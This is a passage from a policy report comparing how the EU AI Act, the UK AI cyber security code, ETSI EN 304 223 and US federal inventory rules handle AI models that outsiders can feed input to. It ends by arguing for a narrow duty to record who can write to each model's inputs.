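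Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires tests before release, against metrics and thresholds that the provider has set in advance. The provider must also write technical documentation, including where the training data came from, and register most Annex III systems in an EU database. The Act doesn't require providers to record who can write to each live input, or organisations to list all their models.

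These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments that year delayed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most systems already on the market by then will be covered only if their design changes significantly.

Annex III leaves out some models that people have strong reasons to attack. The entry on credit scoring excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, and the entry on biometrics excludes systems that only verify that people are who they claim to be, such as ID.me's face check. Lawmakers wrote the list mainly to protect people from unfair or harmful decisions, which helps explain the exclusions but makes the list a poor guide to which models need protection from attackers. None of the insurer's seven models is clearly on the list, because the entry on insurance covers only pricing and risk assessment for life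 and health policies.

### The UK code and ETSI EN 304 223

The UK government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. ETSI, a European standards body, based EN 304 223 on it, so the two have the same 13 principles and very similar requirements. Both use "shall" for their main requirements, but these bind only organisations that choose to follow them or promise to in a contract. EN 304 223 is separate from the standards that the European Commission requested to support the AI Act, so complying with it doesn't create a legal presumption that a system satisfies Article 15 of the Act.

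An organisation that follows either document has to:

- keep a comprehensive inventory of its AI assets, including how they connect to and depend on each other
- analyse threats, and repeat the analysis when it changes a setting
- check and sanitise data and inputs
- document where public training data came from
- give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems
- test the system's security before deployment, preferably with independent testers

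An inventory that includes connections contains most of the information needed for a data-flow graph, but the assessor would still have to mark which sources outsiders can write to. It is unclear how far the requirements apply to simple scoring models, because the documents describe their scope in terms of deep neural networks and generative AI.

### Comparison of the seven documents

| Document | Binding? | Who or what it covers | Listing models | Untrusted inputs | Testing before release |
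|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber AI Profile (draft) | No | Any organisation | Inventory of software and systems | Data-flow maps and data provenance | Part of managing changes and vulnerabilities |
| Control overlays (outline) | No | Users of predictive AI so far | Assumes standard controls are in place | Separate example for public-facing input | Scans, threat modelling and quality metrics |
| AI 100-2 E2025 | No | Anyone who needs the terms | Nothing | Classifies attacks by what the attacker controls | Describes defences but sets no tests |
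| Federal inventory rules and OMB memo | Yes | Most US federal agencies | Annual list, with 20 common uses reported collectively | No field for live inputs | Required for high-impact uses |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 and related articles | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers of high-risk systems | Registration of most Annex III systems | Measures against poisoned data and hostile inputs | Required |
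| ETSI EN 304 223 | No | Developers and operators of AI systems | Inventory of assets and connections | Checks on data and inputs | Required of those who adopt it |
| UK code | No | Developers and operators of AI systems | Inventory of assets and connections | Checks on data and inputs | Required of those who adopt it |

### A chatbot, a credit-scoring model and a staff assistant

Suppose an organisation runs a public chatbot that answers questions about its products, a model that scores loan applicants, and a staff assistant that reads mail from outside the organisation. The table shows the duties it would have if it were a US agency, were a provider in the EU, or followed the UK code or ETSI standard.

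| System | How outsiders reach it | US federal agency | EU AI Act | UK code or ETSI standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | They type to it | Individual entry; no required testing unless high-impact | Must tell users that they are talking to AI; Article 15 doesn't apply | Inventory, threat analysis and testing |
| Credit-scoring model | They fill in applications | Individual entry; testing and impact assessment as a high-impact use | Article 15 and testing, from December 2027 | The same, if the model is in scope |
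| Staff assistant | They send emails | May be part of a collective entry | Usually no duties under Article 15 | Inventory, threat analysis and testing |

The credit-scoring model is subject to the most requirements, but it is probably the hardest of the three to manipulate. An applicant can lie about income, but must use a real or stolen identity and gets few attempts. The staff assistant accepts unlimited emails from anonymous senders and can read confidential files, yet the two binding regimes require the least for it.

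If the organisation used the same assistant to rank job applicants, its duties would change. The assistant would normally count as high-risk in the EU, even with the same mailbox, permissions and language model. But connecting a product chatbot to customers' accounts could make an attack far more damaging without bringing the chatbot under Article 15.

Other laws can fill some of this gap. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, requires organisations to keep personal data appropriately secure, whatever software they use. An AI assistant for staff that leaked customers' details could put its operator in breach, but the law doesn't require the operator to trace who writes the assistant's inputs.

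### Do organisations comply?

Most of the public evidence comes from US agencies, because they have to publish their inventories. They were late with the 2025 inventories. Internal guidance from June 2025 required agencies to submit them to OMB by 4 November, a date that FedScoop notes fell during a government shutdown. The final guidance moved the deadline to 22 December.

Federal agencies' lists grew by roughly 70%, from about 2,133 AI uses in 2024 to more than 3,600 in 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that the growth probably came from both better reporting and new uses, plus a big jump at NASA. The new collective category also makes the two years hard to compare.

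Agencies seem to disagree about which uses are high-impact, and FedScoop found that the number they disclosed varied substantially. In September 2026, the Small Business Administration's inspector general concluded that the agency needed to classify such uses better, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). Misclassifying a use matters more than describing it incompletely, because the agency may then also skip the required testing.

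GAO told the 15 agencies with gaps in their 2022 inventories to add the missing information and align their data with the guidance. But an agency could do both and still not know whether outsiders can manipulate its models, because none of the inventory fields covers this.

There is no comparable record for the other documents. Article 15 doesn't apply yet, NIST's profile and overlays are unfinished, and organisations that follow the UK code or the ETSI standard don't have to report it.

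### Should exposure assessments be mandatory?

The best argument for a legal duty is that people outside the organisation bear much of the harm. If the insurer doesn't check its staff assistant and an attacker steals data through it, customers who had no say in that decision lose their privacy. A duty would also help buyers, who often can't find out what a supplier's model reads. Existing rules based on how a system is used clearly miss some highly exposed systems.

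The objection that nearly every model is exposed is a good argument against requiring a full security test of each exposed model, but a weaker one against requiring organisations to find out which models are exposed. Six of the insurer's seven models are exposed, including a staffing forecast that an attacker would need hundreds of phone calls to shift. If the law required a full test of every exposed model, the insurer would waste money testing that forecast. In Raff and colleagues' cost model, too, a robust model costs many companies more than the losses it would prevent.

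Mandatory records can also be poor. GAO found quality problems in almost half of the US tax authority's entries, even though the law required the agency to keep them. An annual form would also miss a mailbox that someone connected to a model the week after filing. The UK code handles this better by tying threat analysis to changes in the system. A published list of exposed models could help attackers choose targets, but a regulator could inspect the list without publishing it.

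A narrow duty seems easier to defend than a broad one. Organisations that already have to keep an inventory could add a field recording who outside the organisation can write to each model's inputs, and update it whenever those inputs change. Regulators could then require testing only where a manipulated output could cause serious harm. For US agencies, OMB could start by adding that field to its form and requiring individual entries for assistants that read outside mail.
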